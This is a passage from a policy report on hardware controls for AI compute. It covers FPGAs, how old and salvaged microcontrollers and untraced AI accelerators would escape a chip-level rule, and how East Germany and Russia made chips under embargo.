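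The wires run between the blocks in both directions, with switches where they cross. Most FPGAs also have fixed blocks, mainly for memory and multiplication, which lookup tables do badly. *Fast Algorithms for Spiking Neural Network Simulation with FPGAs* (2024) uses an Agilex 7 chip with 487,200 logic modules, 7,110 ordinary memory blocks and 4,510 arithmetic blocks.

A file called a *bitstream* fills the lookup tables, configures the fixed blocks and opens or closes the switches in the wiring, as *ZynqNet* (2020) explains. Most FPGAs lose these settings when the power goes off, so they reload the bitstream from a separate memory chip each time they start.

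### From a blank chip to a computer

The iCE40UP5K, made by the American company Lattice, costs under $10 and has about 5,000 lookup tables. SERV, a free RISC-V processor that, like NanoV, handles one bit at a time, needs about 200 of them. GeekcampSG's *Verifiable Computing Project* outlines the steps for this family of chips.

The user downloads the code that describes SERV and adds a few lines to connect it to memory and to the board's pins. *Synthesis* software converts the code into a netlist, which lists lookup tables, flip-flops and the connections between them. *Place-and-route* software assigns the components to physical blocks and picks the wires that join them. Another program writes the result as a bitstream of about 100 kilobytes, which the user copies to the board over USB. The next time the board starts, the FPGA is a 32-bit processor that runs the user's stored program.

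The software is free and the whole process takes minutes on a laptop. SERV needs at least 32 clock cycles per instruction, so at 16 megahertz it executes up to 500,000 instructions a second, a third more than NanoV. Users can also extend such processors. *RISC-V Based TinyML Accelerator for Depthwise Separable Convolutions in Edge AI* (2025) describes a small AI accelerator attached to VexRiscv, another open processor, on an FPGA.

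A rule requiring a safety check in every processor would not cover the iCE40 at the time of sale, because the chip contains no processor until the customer loads one.

### What flexibility costs

The classic measurement of an FPGA's overhead, Kuon and Rose's *Measuring the Gap Between FPGAs and ASICs* (2007), compared 90 nm FPGA and custom versions of the same circuits. On average, circuits that used only lookup tables and flip-flops took up 35 times as much area on the FPGA. They were 3.4 times slower on the fastest grade of FPGA and 4.6 times slower on the slowest. At the same clock speed, the FPGA used 14 times as much power for switching.

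Most of the extra area is programmable wiring. Kuon and Rose calculated that in one FPGA design, the lookup tables and flip-flops take up 3.4% of the area of a group of logic blocks and its surrounding wiring. A custom chip needs little more than that 3.4%, so the FPGA should be about 100 / 3.4 = 29 times as large, close to the 35 times they measured. Fitting 1/35 as much logic into the same area is like making every feature about six times (√35) as wide. A 90 nm FPGA therefore holds roughly as much logic per square millimeter as a custom chip made at 530 nm, a generation older than the Arduino's.

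Fixed blocks, such as multipliers and memory, narrow the area gap between FPGAs and custom chips because they are already custom circuits. Circuits that used both kinds of block took up 18 times the area of their custom equivalents, and Kuon and Rose estimated that a design using everything on the FPGA would take up less than five times the area.

Newer measurements cover fewer kinds of circuit. Boutros, Yazdanshenas and Betz (2018), in *You Cannot Improve What You Do not Measure*, tested image-recognition networks, which rely heavily on multipliers. Darvishi (2025), in *Pipeline-Stage-Resolved Timing Characterization*, compared one processor on both kinds of chip. *Syn2Logic* (2026) made the same comparison for a simulation of a worm's nervous system. *Real-Time SiPM Pulse Deconvolution for a High-granularity Dual-readout Calorimeter with Neutral Networks* (2026) made it for a network that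 processes particle-detector signals.

| Circuit | Year | Custom chip's node | Extra area on FPGA | Speed gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Various, logic only | 2007 | 90 nm | 35 times | 3.4 to 4.6 times |
| Image recognition | 2018 | 28 nm | 8.7 times | 2.8 to 6.3 times |
| RISC-V processor | 2025 | 7 nm | – | 3.7 times |
| Worm's nervous system | 2026 | 7 nm | – | 2.3 times |
| Particle detector | 2026 | 28 nm | – | 6 times |

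The speed gap has changed little since 2007. Darvishi's figure probably overstates the gap because the FPGA used an older 20 nm process. Wiring accounted for about 68% of the delay on that FPGA's slowest path, compared with about 27% on the custom chip.

These overheads rarely matter for a controller, which needs little logic and can run slowly. FPGAs are also much cheaper than custom chips in small quantities. *A Quarter of a Century of Neuromorphic Architectures on FPGAs* (2025) estimates that a powerful FPGA costs thousands of dollars and that creating a comparable custom chip costs 100 to 1,000 times as much.

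### Running language models

A language model generates one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the chip must read most of the model's weights, the numbers set during training. When a chip serves one user, memory speed therefore usually matters more than arithmetic speed. This favors FPGAs, since the larger ones have the same kind of fast memory as GPUs.

Yang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Cruella*, ran Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, on AMD's Alveo U55C card. It produced 36.8 tokens a second, much faster than people read, and drew 67 watts. The card reads 6.73 gigabytes per token and its memory can supply 460 gigabytes a second, so the most it could produce is

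460 / 6.73 ≈ 68 tokens per second

and it reached just over half of that. Nvidia's A40, a GPU of about the same age, was 2.1 times as fast on this model with short texts. Across all the models tested, the A40 drew 4.7 times as much power on average and used 1.75 times as much energy per token. With long texts, it was 4.2 times as fast on average and its energy use was only 18% higher.

The U55C also ran GPT-OSS-20B, a model with about 20 billion weights, most of them stored in a 4-bit format that was standardized in 2023, after the card went on sale. Yang and colleagues added the format by loading a new bitstream, whereas the A40 has to convert the numbers in software.

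Other FPGAs have beaten GPUs outright, but only under favorable conditions. In *LUT-LLM* (2025), AMD's newer V80 card ran a model with 1.7 billion weights 1.2 times as fast as an Nvidia A100 using 8-bit numbers, and used less energy. But the paper estimates that the A100 would win with a 32-billion-weight model in 4-bit numbers. *SymbolicLight V2* (2026) reports 643 tokens a second on an FPGA and 407 on Nvidia's RTX 5090, and the FPGA used about a ninth of the energy. That comparison is weak evidence because the FPGA used integers while the GPU used 32-bit floating-point numbers, which take more energy to process.

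Much larger models would need many cards. Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model, has 2.8 trillion weights. At 4.25 bits each, the weights fill about 1,500 gigabytes, so it would take at least 93 U55C cards with 16 gigabytes each just to hold them. A model can be split across FPGAs. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a system that ran a much smaller model on four cards, and notes that Microsoft used FPGAs at scale to run AI models for its Bing search engine.

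### Why FPGAs are poor at training

The results above mostly come from serving one request at a time. A GPU that handles many requests together reads each weight once and uses it for all of them, so arithmetic speed becomes the limit. The V80 and the A100 are both 7 nm chips, but *LUT-LLM* gives peak rates for 8-bit arithmetic of 25 trillion operations a second for the V80 and 624 trillion for the A100. *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* (2025) concludes that using an FPGA as a slower GPU for large batches is rarely worthwhile.

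Training is even less suitable. It processes large batches and usually needs more precise numbers than running a finished model does, as Boutros, Arora and Betz (2024), in *Field-Programmable Gate Array Architecture for Deep Learning*, point out. In 16-bit arithmetic, the V80 manages 5.3 trillion operations a second and the A100 manages 312 trillion, or 59 times as many. If GPT-4's 25,000 chips were all A100s, matching them would take

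25,000 × 59 ≈ 1.5 million V80 cards

At 190 watts each, the cards would draw about 280 megawatts. The V80 figure assumes the 250-megahertz clock that *LUT-LLM* achieved, but at twice that speed the job would still need over 700,000 cards. Manufacturers have begun adding blocks designed for AI arithmetic to some FPGAs, which narrows the gap. These FPGAs are already partly AI accelerators, so a regulator could treat them as such.

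### Precursor and the case for an open processor

Some people use FPGAs because they do not want to trust a processor that someone else designed. Andrew "bunnie" Huang, a hardware engineer known for hacking Microsoft's Xbox, announced a handheld device called Precursor in 2020. It has a keyboard, a screen and two FPGAs, a Xilinx Spartan 7 and the Lattice iCE40UP5K used in the example above, according to Hackaday's *Bunnie's Betrusted Makes First Appearance as Mobile FPGA Based SoC Development Kit* (2020).

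Huang is concerned that buyers have no practical way to verify that a finished processor contains only what its maker claims. Bunnie Studios' *Evaluating Precursor's Hardware Security* explains that users configure Precursor's processor after the device leaves the factory. The device can also generate its own secret keys, so the factory never has them. In *Precursor*, a talk about the project, Huang adds that users can repair the processor or build in their own defenses. According to Bunnie Studios, his team has used this flexibility to add a circuit that improves the device's random numbers.

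The user still has to trust the FPGA and the software that produces the bitstream. In a talk transcribed on diyhpl.us, the project's developers acknowledge that these tools are too complicated for anyone to be sure they contain no back doors. But a factory trying to tamper with the processor would not know where on the chip each user's processor will be.

A compulsory check would require Precursor's users to trust a fixed circuit that they cannot inspect. If the FPGA loaded only approved bitstreams, users would also need permission to repair their own processors. Other security projects would face the same problem. For example, *Breaking the Trust Dependence on Third Party Processes for Reconfigurable Secure Hardware* (Coughlin, Cusack and colleagues, 2019) describes using FPGAs to protect a password manager without relying on a chipmaker to hold the keys.

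### Who supplies FPGAs

Large FPGAs are fairly easy to control. Altera and AMD (which bought Xilinx) sell most of them, and both depend on leading fabs. The Wassenaar Arrangement lists FPGAs that have more than 700 digital input and output connections, or high-speed links that can send at least 500 gigabits a second in total. Exporting those generally requires a license.

The iCE40UP5K is far below both limits. Many companies, including Gowin in China, sell small FPGAs, and hobbyists can buy them from shops. Researchers have also made small open-source FPGAs through shared runs at SkyWater. A foundry that examined such a layout could tell that it was an FPGA but not what its owner would load onto it.

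### Could a new FPGA refuse a design?

Many FPGAs already have most of the hardware needed to block unauthorized designs. Their owners can store a key on the chip, which then accepts only bitstreams protected with that key. Companies use this feature to prevent copying and tampering. A regulator could require manufacturers to install the regulator's key instead, so that each chip would load only designs the regulator had signed.

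Any such protection has to work from the start. In 2020 researchers at Ruhr University Bochum and the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy broke the bitstream encryption of Xilinx's 7 series, which includes Precursor's main chip. The flaw is in the silicon, so no update can fix it.

Someone also has to decide which designs to sign. A foundry would face the same problem, but there are many more FPGA designs to decide on, because an engineer may change one several times a day.

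Software could do part of the review. A bitstream describes the whole circuit, and volunteers have worked out the format for the iCE40 and several other families, so a program can recover the netlist. Comparing files isn't enough to spot a known processor, however, because the same design can be laid out in many ways. Darvishi ran one processor through place-and-route with 30 different random starting points and got top speeds from 472 to 510 megahertz. A checker would have to compare the connections instead of the positions, and even small changes to a design alter some connections. There is also no sharp line between a processor and other circuits that follow a stored list of steps.

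AI accelerators are hard to recognize by their heavy use of arithmetic, because radar and video circuits also need many multipliers and *LUT-LLM* replaces much of the multiplication with lookups in stored tables. Memory traffic may be a better clue, since a language model has to read its weights repeatedly however it does the arithmetic. On many large FPGAs, this traffic passes through fixed memory controllers, which a manufacturer could equip with a meter. No one appears to have tested this on FPGAs. Ansari reports that software in data centers has identified AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and memory traffic, but nobody has systematically tested it against users who try to disguise their work.

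The most workable rule would probably require signed designs only on large FPGAs, which have fewer buyers and can run language models. It would exempt Precursor and hobby boards, but it would not address controllers.

Even that rule would take years to have much effect. Ansari cites an estimate that built-in controls for AI chips would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to become widespread, and FPGAs are unlikely to be faster. Manufacturers could not add the check to FPGAs already sold, because the circuit that loads the bitstream is fixed. A check inside the bitstream would not help, since the owner could load a different bitstream. Older models also stay in production for a long time. AMD has promised to supply the 7 series, which dates from around 2010, until at least 2035, so new chips without a check would keep reaching the market unless the rule also covered existing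 product lines.

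## How far would old, stockpiled and salvaged chips go?

If every new chip had a safety check starting tomorrow, people could still use old, unregulated controllers for decades. Manufacturers sell more than 20 billion controllers a year for about a dollar each, and unused ones last at least 20 years in storage. AI accelerators are far scarcer. The world has about 20 million frontier AI chips, and researchers can name the owners of most of them. But perhaps a million have no known owner, about 40 times as many as OpenAI used to train GPT-4.

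### How many controllers there are

Estimates of annual microcontroller sales differ. IC Insights' *Microcontrollers Get a Lift from Automotive After 2021 Rebound* (2022) puts 2021 shipments at 30.9 billion, at an average price of $0.64. For 2025, the research firm Omdia estimated revenue of $22.1 billion, according to heise online's *Europe's microcontroller market leaders*, and TechInsights' *McClean Report February 2025* (2025) forecast an average price of $1.01. Together those figures imply shipments of about 22 billion. The firms may define a microcontroller differently, so sales did not necessarily fall. Even 22 billion is nearly three for every person on Earth, and Yole Group's *Status of the Microcontroller Industry 2026* (2026) predicts the market will grow by well over 10% in 2026.

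Some companies specialize in holding old stock. Rochester Electronics, an American supplier of discontinued chips, says it has over 15 billion packaged devices and 12 billion unpackaged dies, but does not say how many are controllers. *Too cheap to matter* (Friday, Roussilhe and colleagues, 2026) reports that companies sell more than 400 billion chips each year. Controllers make up about 5% of these. If Rochester's stock had the same share, it would include about 750 million packaged controllers. This is a very rough guess, since 2.9 billion of its devices come from Nexperia, which mostly makes simpler parts.

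How long such a stock would last depends on who uses it. The world economy would use up 750 million controllers in less than two weeks, so ordinary manufacturers could not avoid the rule for long by stockpiling. A weapons program needs far fewer. In 2024 President Zelensky said that Ukraine could make four million drones a year. If each drone uses five controllers, one for each of its four motors and one for flight control, production at that rate would take 20 million controllers a year, and 750 million would last nearly 40 years.

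Putting a check in every new controller would also take a long time. Omdia estimates that five companies have about 80% of the market, which would help a regulator, but dozens of smaller firms share the rest. SoftBank, which owns the British processor company Arm, says many chips based on Arm's designs stay in production for a decade or more. Manufacturers would have to redesign or withdraw these older products.

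### How long unused and working chips last

The main worry with an old unused chip is that solder may no longer stick to its metal contacts. In *Long Term Storage Evaluation of Semiconductor Devices*, Smith, Lange and colleagues tested 56 batches that Texas Instruments had stored for 10 to 21 years, including at least three batches of controllers. They soldered 483 chips and none failed. If more than about 0.6% of such chips were bad, the chance of seeing no failures would be less than 5%.

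*Why Date Code Restrictions Are Obsolete* (Deisz) reports similar tests at Rochester on chips 8 to 22 years old. Standard laboratory tests found a defect in over a quarter of the batches, but the failures were unrelated to age, and chips soldered to real circuit boards had no defects. Both companies benefit from showing that old stock is good, but the physics supports them. According to *Datecode Selectivity & Shelf Life of Hermetic Packages* (Biddle), nothing inside an unpowered chip in an airtight package wears out under normal storage. Most controllers come in plastic packages, which let in some moisture, so they need dry storage.

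Chips slow with use because heat and voltage gradually change their transistors, so signals take longer to cross the chip. Manufacturers allow for this by rating each chip below its true top speed. In *Ageing Monitoring for Commercial Microcontrollers Based on Timing Windows*, Lanzieri, Kral and colleagues (2026) used heat as a stand-in for age and found that warming eight controllers from 20 to 80 °C lowered their top speed by up to 14%. This does not show how many years a controller lasts, and *A Review of Techniques for Ageing Detection and Monitoring on Embedded Systems* (2023) notes that studies of controllers' useful lifetime are missing. It also notes that many users run commercial parts beyond their guaranteed lifespans. An owner can often keep a slowing chip working by lowering its clock speed.

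### Flying a drone with one controller

Lanzieri and colleagues tested the STM32F103, a 32-bit controller from the European company STMicroelectronics that runs at up to 72 megahertz. Early hobby drone boards such as the Naze32 used the same family of chip.

A drone with four rotors tips over unless something keeps correcting it. Up to a thousand times a second, the controller reads a gyroscope and compares the drone's rotation with the rotation the pilot wants. The difference is the error. For each of the three axes, the controller computes

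correction = P × error + I × accumulated error + D × rate of change of error

where P, I and D are fixed numbers chosen to suit the drone. It then combines the three corrections into a speed for each motor. At 72 megahertz it has 72,000 clock cycles for each round, enough for the arithmetic and for reading the pilot's radio signal.

The same chip cannot find a target in a camera image. A black-and-white frame of 640 by 480 pixels takes about 307 kilobytes, while the version that Lanzieri and colleagues tested has 20 kilobytes of working memory. A drone that steers itself by camera needs a larger processor, such as the one in a phone.

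### Language models on a controller

Newer controllers can run very small AI models. In July 2026 a developer called slvDev released esp32-ai, a language model with 28.9 million weights that runs on the ESP32-S3 chip. The chip costs about $10, according to TechRadar's *The next age of LLMs?*. It has only 512 kilobytes of fast memory, so most of the model stays in slower flash storage. Earlier models on similar chips had at most about 260,000 weights, according to Circuit Digest's *ESP32-S3 Runs a 28.9-Million-Parameter LLM* (2026).

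*te-comp* (2026) describes a story-writing model on a $25 car controller, and *Opt.Gear-1M* turns short written commands into actions that the circuit board carries out. *Oído* (2026) and *Streaming Speech Recognition on a Microcontroller* (2026) describe systems that transcribe speech.

| Project | Weights | Chip | Speed | Task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Opt.Gear-1M* | 1 million | STM32H7 | 20 tokens a second | Interprets short commands |
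| *te-comp* | 8.3 million | NXP S32K3 | 1 token a second | Writes simple stories |
| esp32-ai | 28.9 million | ESP32-S3 | 9.9 tokens a second | Writes simple stories |
| *Oído* | 13 million | ESP32-S3 | 2 seconds per second of speech | Transcribes speech |
| *Streaming Speech Recognition on a Microcontroller* | 65.7 million | ESP32-P4 | 0.7 seconds per second of speech | Transcribes speech |

A machine with chips like these could follow simple spoken commands without a network connection, but it could not plan anything. The esp32-ai model writes at the level of a three- or four-year-old and cannot answer questions. Kimi K3 has about 100,000 times as many weights.

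Pooling controllers would not make a useful accelerator either. The *te-comp* chip does 16.6 million multiplications and additions in 1.15 seconds, or about 29 million operations a second. An Nvidia A100 does up to 312 trillion. Matching 25,000 of them, the number of chips used for GPT-4, would take

25,000 × 312 trillion / 29 million ≈ 270 billion controllers

or about 12 years of world sales, even if the controllers lost no time exchanging data.

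### Salvaging chips from discarded products

People throw away huge numbers of working controllers. British consumers alone bought more than a billion cheap gadgets such as handheld fans in 2024 and have already discarded half of them, according to Friday and colleagues. Single-use loggers that record shipment temperatures contain a reprogrammable 32-megahertz controller, according to *Keeping Single-Use Temperature Loggers Out of Landfills*. Phones are a richer source. UC San Diego reports that people discard 1.5 billion a year, with about 75% of the processor's lifespan remaining.

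Getting a usable supply out of this waste is harder. At a workshop, Friday and colleagues took apart toys, a bike light, a battery charger and a digital pregnancy test. They found mostly small controllers with 16 to 20 pins, but many had no markings, and data sheets were hard to find. In the cheapest toys, the bare chip sat under a blob of resin and would probably have broken during removal. Some controllers also can't be reprogrammed. I-Connect007's *Knocking Down the Bone Pile* warns that salvaged parts can have hidden damage that makes them fail early.

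A used chip can be identified by how its memory cells start up. *Ageing Analysis of Embedded SRAM on a Large-Scale Testbed Using Machine Learning* (2023) found that about half of the cells in a new chip start up as ones and half as zeros, and that use changes this balance. This helps a buyer spot a recycled part sold as new, but it does not help a regulator locate one.

With new controllers at about a dollar each, salvage makes sense only for someone who cannot buy them.

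### Foreign chips in Russian weapons

Russia's war in Ukraine shows what a country does when others refuse to sell it chips and its own fabs cannot replace them. In 2022 the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British think tank, examined 27 Russian military systems and found at least 450 types of foreign component, most of them from American companies. In 2023 the Kyiv School of Economics counted 1,057 foreign components in 58 pieces of Russian equipment. Many were ordinary commercial parts. The Orlan-10, a Russian surveillance drone, uses a controller from STMicroelectronics.

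In May 2022 the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, told senators that Ukrainians had found Russian equipment full of chips from dishwashers and refrigerators. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, made a similar claim that September. Neither gave an example that others could check. Exports of household appliances to Armenia and Kazakhstan rose sharply that year, which might mean that Russia was salvaging their chips. But Russian shoppers also needed a new way to get appliances after Western brands left, so the trade figures don't show whether chips were salvaged.

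Salvage was probably a minor source of chips at most, because Russia could still buy new parts through other countries. Reuters and RUSI found customs records showing that at least $2.6 billion of computer and electronic components entered Russia over seven months in 2022. Appliances also lack some of the specialized chips used in missiles, such as large FPGAs.

Unlike these sanctions, a worldwide rule would stop smugglers from buying new chips without the check. But smuggled or salvaged old controllers would still work, and Russia's experience suggests that a determined state can get them in large numbers.

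### Counting AI accelerators

Accelerators are much easier to count. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses data from the research group Epoch AI, which linked 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, or 78%, to the company that owns them. Of the other 4.5 million, Epoch attributes 1.12 million to China. The remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners.

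Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these, leaving about a million unaccounted for. They treat that as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. A million chips in one place would be hard to hide, and the unaccounted-for chips are probably spread among many owners. A chip's location can be unknown even when its owner is known, and Epoch's survey of large data centers found the sites of only 15% of the chips. The count leaves out consumer graphics cards, which can also run AI models. *Compute Regeneration through Re-Productization* (2026) mentions a project that tests whether discarded GPUs can still do data center work.

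Barnett (2026) judges in *The Closing Window* that tracking new production is "considerably easier" than tracking chips already sold. A few plants make nearly all advanced AI chips, only three firms make their high-speed memory, and TSMC does most of the packaging. Inspectors at those plants could record every chip before it reached a customer, and governments could stop production if tracking failed.

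Chips already sold have no such checkpoint. Smugglers leave few reliable records, and governments may refuse to let rivals inspect military data centers. States that expect a ban might also stockpile chips. Barnett adds that widespread proliferation might be effectively irreversible. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favors halting frontier AI development, and the comparison is based on judgment rather than measurement. But the reasoning is strong, and Koopmanschap and Barten similarly argue that once every new chip goes to a monitored site, the search for hidden chips only has to cover those that existed when the agreement began.

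### Preserving a record of every chip

That search would be easier with a trustworthy list of the chips that exist. In *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips*, nacicankaya proposes that TSMC protect its production records against later tampering. Chipmakers commonly burn an identifying number into each die by blowing fuses. The number typically encodes the production lot, the wafer and the die's position on the wafer. An inspector can read it through test pins on the circuit board without opening the package. Blowing more fuses could corrupt the number, but changing it to a chosen value would require opening the chip and rebuilding part of the circuit.

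TSMC would turn each identifier into a *hash*, a short code that changes completely if the data changes. It would then hash the codes together in pairs and repeat until a single hash remained. TSMC would publish only the last one, which reveals nothing about individual chips. To prove later that a chip was on a list of 20 million, it would disclose that chip's identifier and about 25 of the intermediate hashes, and anyone could check that they lead to the published hash. If an employee had deleted or altered an entry, the result would no longer match the published hash.

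The proposal is cheap and would be worth carrying out before any dispute begins. It assumes that TSMC has kept complete records, which the company has not confirmed. It also cannot show that the original list was truthful or where any chip went after leaving the plant. Inspectors would have to match the list against chips they had seen, then count the unmatched identifiers to find how many chips were still unaccounted for.

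Nothing similar would work for controllers. Each STM32F103 has a unique 96-bit serial number, but nobody records which toy or pump it ends up in.

### How fast the old stock would shrink

Suppose manufacturers have sold 22 billion controllers a year, with two-thirds going into products that last 7 years and the rest into cars and machines that last 20. Deisz gives typical lifetimes of under 7 years for consumer, computing and communications products. Rochester Electronics' *The Effects of Long-Term Storage on Solderability of Semiconductor Components* reports that industrial and military products can need the same chips for 30 years or more, so 20 years is a mid-range figure.

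Meta's training of Llama 3 gives a rough failure rate for accelerators. Over 54 days, faulty GPUs or their memory caused 220 interruptions among 16,384 H100s, a rate equivalent to about 9% of the chips per year. Some of those chips probably worked again after a restart, so the table may overstate the losses.

| Years after the rule | Old controllers still in service | Survivors of 1 million untraced accelerators |
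|---|---|---|
| 0 | 250 billion | 1,000,000 |
| 5 | 140 billion | 620,000 |
| 10 | 73 billion | 390,000 |
| 15 | 37 billion | 240,000 |
| 20 | almost none | 150,000 |

The controller column includes only chips in working products. Chips in storage and in discarded products would add to it. Existing stock therefore already meets the need for unregulated controllers, and would keep doing so for at least 20 years, since a controller does not become obsolete for someone whose machine needs nothing faster.

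Existing accelerators would be enough for a large training run only if one owner could gather tens of thousands of untraced chips. Old accelerators fall behind new ones within a few years, but better algorithms let them do more. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of AI ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If it kept falling at even the slowest of these rates, a model that takes 25,000 chips to train today would take about 100 of the same chips in five years, few enough to fit in a shipping container.

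## How did embargoed states fare at making their own chips?

East Germany in the 1980s and Russia since 2022 both made simple chips in large numbers while Western governments barred the sale of modern chipmaking tools to them. Neither got close to the leading edge or managed to hide what it was buying. East Germany smuggled in much of the equipment it wanted but could not make advanced chips at a sensible cost. Russia keeps old fabs running on secondhand and Chinese machines and struggles to get parts and materials.

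### East Germany buys its way in

In 1977 the Central Committee of East Germany's ruling party learned that the country was up to nine years behind the world's leaders in microelectronics, according to *On the way to world class* (Marotz, 2021). The party responded with money and espionage. From 1986 to 1990 it put about 7% of the country's industrial investment into microelectronics, according to Wikipedia's article *Kombinat Mikroelektronik Erfurt*. *Out of Sight* (Zatlin, 2008), a history based on secret-police files, puts the cost of the whole effort at 14 billion West German marks.

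The main obstacle was CoCom, a committee through which the United States and its allies restricted exports of militarily useful technology to communist states. To get around it, the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, relied on Gerhardt Ronneberger, an electrical engineer who ran the electronics industry's import-export firm. He got a computer-aided design machine past customs by giving it a false description in the middle of an overly long shipping list, and brought in polished silicon wafers on a falsified bill of sale.

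Ronneberger's biggest deal was with Toshiba, which agreed in 1985 to supply the equipment and know-how for making 256-kilobit memory chips for DM 25 million. Two years later, the CIA revealed that Toshiba had sold restricted lathes to the Soviet Union. Fearing a second scandal, the company offered to return 95% of the money if the East Germans destroyed all evidence of the deal, including the chip designs. Ronneberger made copies of the design templates, then broke the copies and bathed them in acid while Toshiba's representatives watched, and East Germany kept the originals.

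One East German buyer paid 30 to 80% more than the normal price for embargoed goods, but he usually got them. An embargoed chipmaker has to get machines, run them at a useful yield, keep them supplied and keep the effort secret. East Germany did best at getting machines.

### Costly chips and cheap ones

Running the machines went much worse. The factories had trouble keeping their cleanrooms clean enough, and the bottlenecks of a planned economy delayed mass production. Each 256-kilobit chip cost more than 566 East German marks to make, not counting hidden subsidies, while similar chips sold in Western Europe for the equivalent of 18 to 54. Low yield probably explains part of that gap, since

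cost per working chip = cost of a wafer / (chips per wafer × yield)

Small production runs also raise the cost of a wafer, however, and Zatlin gives no yield figures that would separate the two.

East Germany's one-megabit chip was supposed to show that the country had caught up. The government commissioned it in 1986 from a research center in Dresden, which worked with the optics company Carl Zeiss Jena. On September 12, 1988, the developers presented the chip to the country's leader, Erich Honecker, but staff had swapped it for a similar one shortly beforehand, according to Heinz Nixdorf MuseumsForum's *Speicherbaustein U61000C*. Western firms were already developing four-megabit chips, and the East German chip never reached mass production.

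Processors followed the same pattern. East German engineers copied Western designs. The table compares the year each original came out with the year of its copy.

| Western processor | Year | East German copy | Year | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zilog Z80 (8-bit) | 1976 | U880 | 1980 | 4 years |
| Zilog Z8000 (16-bit) | 1979 | U8000 | 1984 | 5 years |
| Intel 80286 (16-bit) | 1982 | U80601 | 1989 | 7 years |
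| DEC MicroVAX (32-bit) | 1985 | U80701 | 1989 | 4 years |

These dates make the program look more successful than it was, because the 32-bit copy existed only as samples in 1989. Zatlin finds that mass production of 16-bit processors began seven and a half years after they were introduced in the United States. He concludes that espionage did not narrow the gap, since a chipmaker has to master one generation of technology before moving on to the next.

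Like the East Germans, Soviet engineers copied Western chips, cloning Intel's 8080 processor in the 1970s. The two countries also shared what they stole. The CIA's declassified report *Science and Technology in the German Democratic Republic* judged that Soviet intelligence was certain to receive everything the East Germans collected.

Yet the same industry made simple chips in large numbers. A single plant in Frankfurt an der Oder, with 8,200 employees, produced 110 million integrated circuits in 1989, about 70% of the national total. Most were much simpler than a processor. But the U880, a complete 8-bit processor that can control a motor or a valve, stayed in production until about 1996, six years after German reunification. By 1980, East Germany could already make a chip good enough for an unregulated controller.

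### Supplies and secrets

East German chipmakers also needed a steady supply of smuggled materials and components, but smuggling was expensive and unreliable. In 1984 a camper van carrying 15,855 chips, worth about DM 660,000, caught fire outside a hotel after crossing the border, and the fire destroyed nearly half the chips. Stasi officers suspected sabotage but found no proof. The state could absorb such losses, so supply problems slowed the program but did not stop it.

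East Germany repeatedly failed to keep its efforts secret. West German authorities arrested Ronneberger on a train in March 1982, carrying a suspicious amount of cash, and held him until October. The courts threw out the spying charge for lack of evidence. A colleague with whom he was having an affair had been arrested as an American spy in 1979. In another case, an East German bank sent a letter of credit for an illegal purchase to the wrong Swiss bank, which opened an account and wrote to the seller's company about it. By 1988 Ronneberger conceded that Western agencies had assembled a "mosaic" of the industry's needs from his colleagues' loose talk.

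Western agencies knew a lot about the program and arrested several of its suppliers, but the buying continued because other businessmen were willing to replace them. A state's chip program is therefore much easier to detect than to stop.

### What Russia's fabs can make

Russia's largest chipmaker, Mikron, makes chips on 65 to 250 nm processes, according to TrendForce, but Tom's Hardware's *Russia completes development of 30-year-old outdated lithography tool* puts its finest process at 90 nm. Another company, NM-Tech, is rebuilding the plant of the bankrupt chipmaker Angstrem-T, partly with used machines from the American company AMD. NM-Tech says it has mastered 250 and 130 nm production and is developing a 90 nm process, according to Dexter (2026), in *В России запустят крупную фабрику мощностью 15 тыс. пластин в месяц*. It hopes to process 15,000 wafers a month by 2028, and its planned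 products include a RISC-V microcontroller.

Dexter also quotes an industry estimate that Russian fabs are processing about 8,000 wafers of 200 mm a month, while the country needs about 30,000. That is a serious shortage for an economy, but it is plenty for controllers. A 200 mm wafer has room for about 2,900 chips of 10 square millimeters. Even at the 57% yield implied by Motorola's defect density in 1974, the output would be

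8,000 × 2,900 × 0.57 ≈ 13 million controllers a month

if the fabs made nothing else. Six or seven weeks of that would cover four million drones with five controllers each. In practice the fabs also make power chips, sensors and other parts, and Russian weapons still contain many foreign controllers. Engineers may simply have preferred proven foreign parts that they could still buy.

### Russia's own lithography machine

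Russia has a new lithography machine built without Western suppliers, an achievement that East Germany's smuggling could not provide. The Zelenograd Nanotechnology Center (ZNTC), near Moscow, developed it with Planar, a company in Belarus. It prints 350 nm features on 200 mm wafers, using a solid-state laser instead of the mercury lamp that machines of this class usually have. ZNTC entered the business in 2021 and had the machine on sale by April 2026, according to www1.ru's *Domestic Lithographer Goes into Production* (2026). Dexter reports that the first production model is due to reach its buyer this December.

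Tom's Hardware calls the design decades out of date and notes that it is coarser than the processes at Russia's main fabs, which could use it only for their less critical layers. That is a fair commercial judgment, but the machine could still print a useful controller, since the Arduino's chip is made on a 350 nm process. Each exposure covers 484 square millimeters and a large accelerator measures about 800, so the machine could not print a full-size accelerator, even a crude one, in a single exposure.

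The next step is a 130 nm model. *Россия и Белоруссия совместно создали литограф для производства 130-нанометровых чипов* (Dexter, 2026) reports that the deputy prime minister, Denis Manturov, announced a prototype in September 2026 with a Russian-made excimer laser, the kind of gas laser that finer lithography needs. ZNTC is testing it internally, and volume production is unlikely before 2029, according to *Russian firm completes country's first 130nm-capable chipmaking tool* (Shilov, 2026). CNews reports that Russian engineers have also built a 150 nm electron-beam machine that can make photomasks or write directly on wafers.

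Russia's official plans are far more ambitious. A government roadmap called for production at 90 nm by the end of 2025, 28 nm by 2027 and 14 nm by 2030. Russia's 130 nm machine is still in testing, so the country has no realistic prospect of meeting the later dates with its own equipment. In *Russia unveils 10-year roadmap for EUV lithography development*, Lee and Kuo describe a still unrealized plan for an EUV machine that would use 11.2 nm light.

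### Old machines and foreign materials

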